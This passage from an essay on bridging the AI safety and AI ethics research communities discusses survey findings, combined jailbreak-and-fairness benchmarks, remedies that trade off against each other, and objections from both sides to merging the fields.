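Researchers who share data or access still have limited time. In a survey by Bo and colleagues, 93 safety and ethics researchers named shortages of time, money and participants as the main obstacles to studying how AI affects people. Computing time is also limited, even when searches for present and future risks use the same tools on the same model.

The communities also disagree about what counts as good evidence. In the survey, researchers with technical backgrounds tended to value studies of people less and worked with other disciplines less often. One interviewee complained that "people have this obsession with a single metric". Most participants came through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the disagreement may be greater elsewhere.

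Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that would require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. This could work if the model had to pass each part separately. An average would be worse than two separate tests, because a model that scored 95 for resisting jailbreaks and 55 for fairness would get 75 overall, which would hide its low fairness score.

Many remedies help with only one kind of risk. Correcting hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants does not stop an agent from attacking a power grid, and better protection against model theft does not help those applicants. Kasirzadeh recommends different oversight for each of her two types of catastrophe. She wants central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, but many separate bodies to watch for harms that build up in different parts of society.

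Some remedies for one kind of risk make the other worse. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine it for bias, but also gives criminals a copy. Reading users' conversations may help a company catch someone planning an attack, but it is a form of surveillance that ethics researchers have long opposed.

### Objections to merging the fields

Some ethics researchers think closer ties with AI safety would make them less effective critics of AI companies. A joint project on hiring software will probably produce better hiring software, while an independent critic is freer to argue that employers shouldn't use it at all. AI safety also has far more money, so its funders could choose the questions. Although they report that some critics reject bridging the divide altogether, Bristow and colleagues believe most people support it if each side makes reasonable concessions. For example, some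 ethics researchers want the safety side to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, but they take this objection seriously and accept that confrontation may be more useful where compromise would help a company look responsible without changing what it does. Kasirzadeh also works for Google DeepMind, so critics may wonder how much confrontation she would welcome. But they argue only that the communities should work on shared problems, not that they should merge.

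People who fear extinction worry instead that a merged field would neglect that risk. Bristow and colleagues say these people see work that deals only with present harms as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. In a merged field, researchers might drift towards problems they can measure in existing products, because these lead to publishable results sooner. MIRI already complains that most alignment research avoids the hardest parts of the problem, and a merger could make this worse. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint from engineers that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model.

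These are good reasons to keep separate organisations, with separate budgets and the freedom to disagree, but much weaker reasons to keep separate incident records or negotiate separately with companies for access. The terms of that access matter more to the ethics side. If a company can stop evaluators from publishing their findings, or limit them to suggesting improvements, ethics researchers would give up their independence in return for better data.
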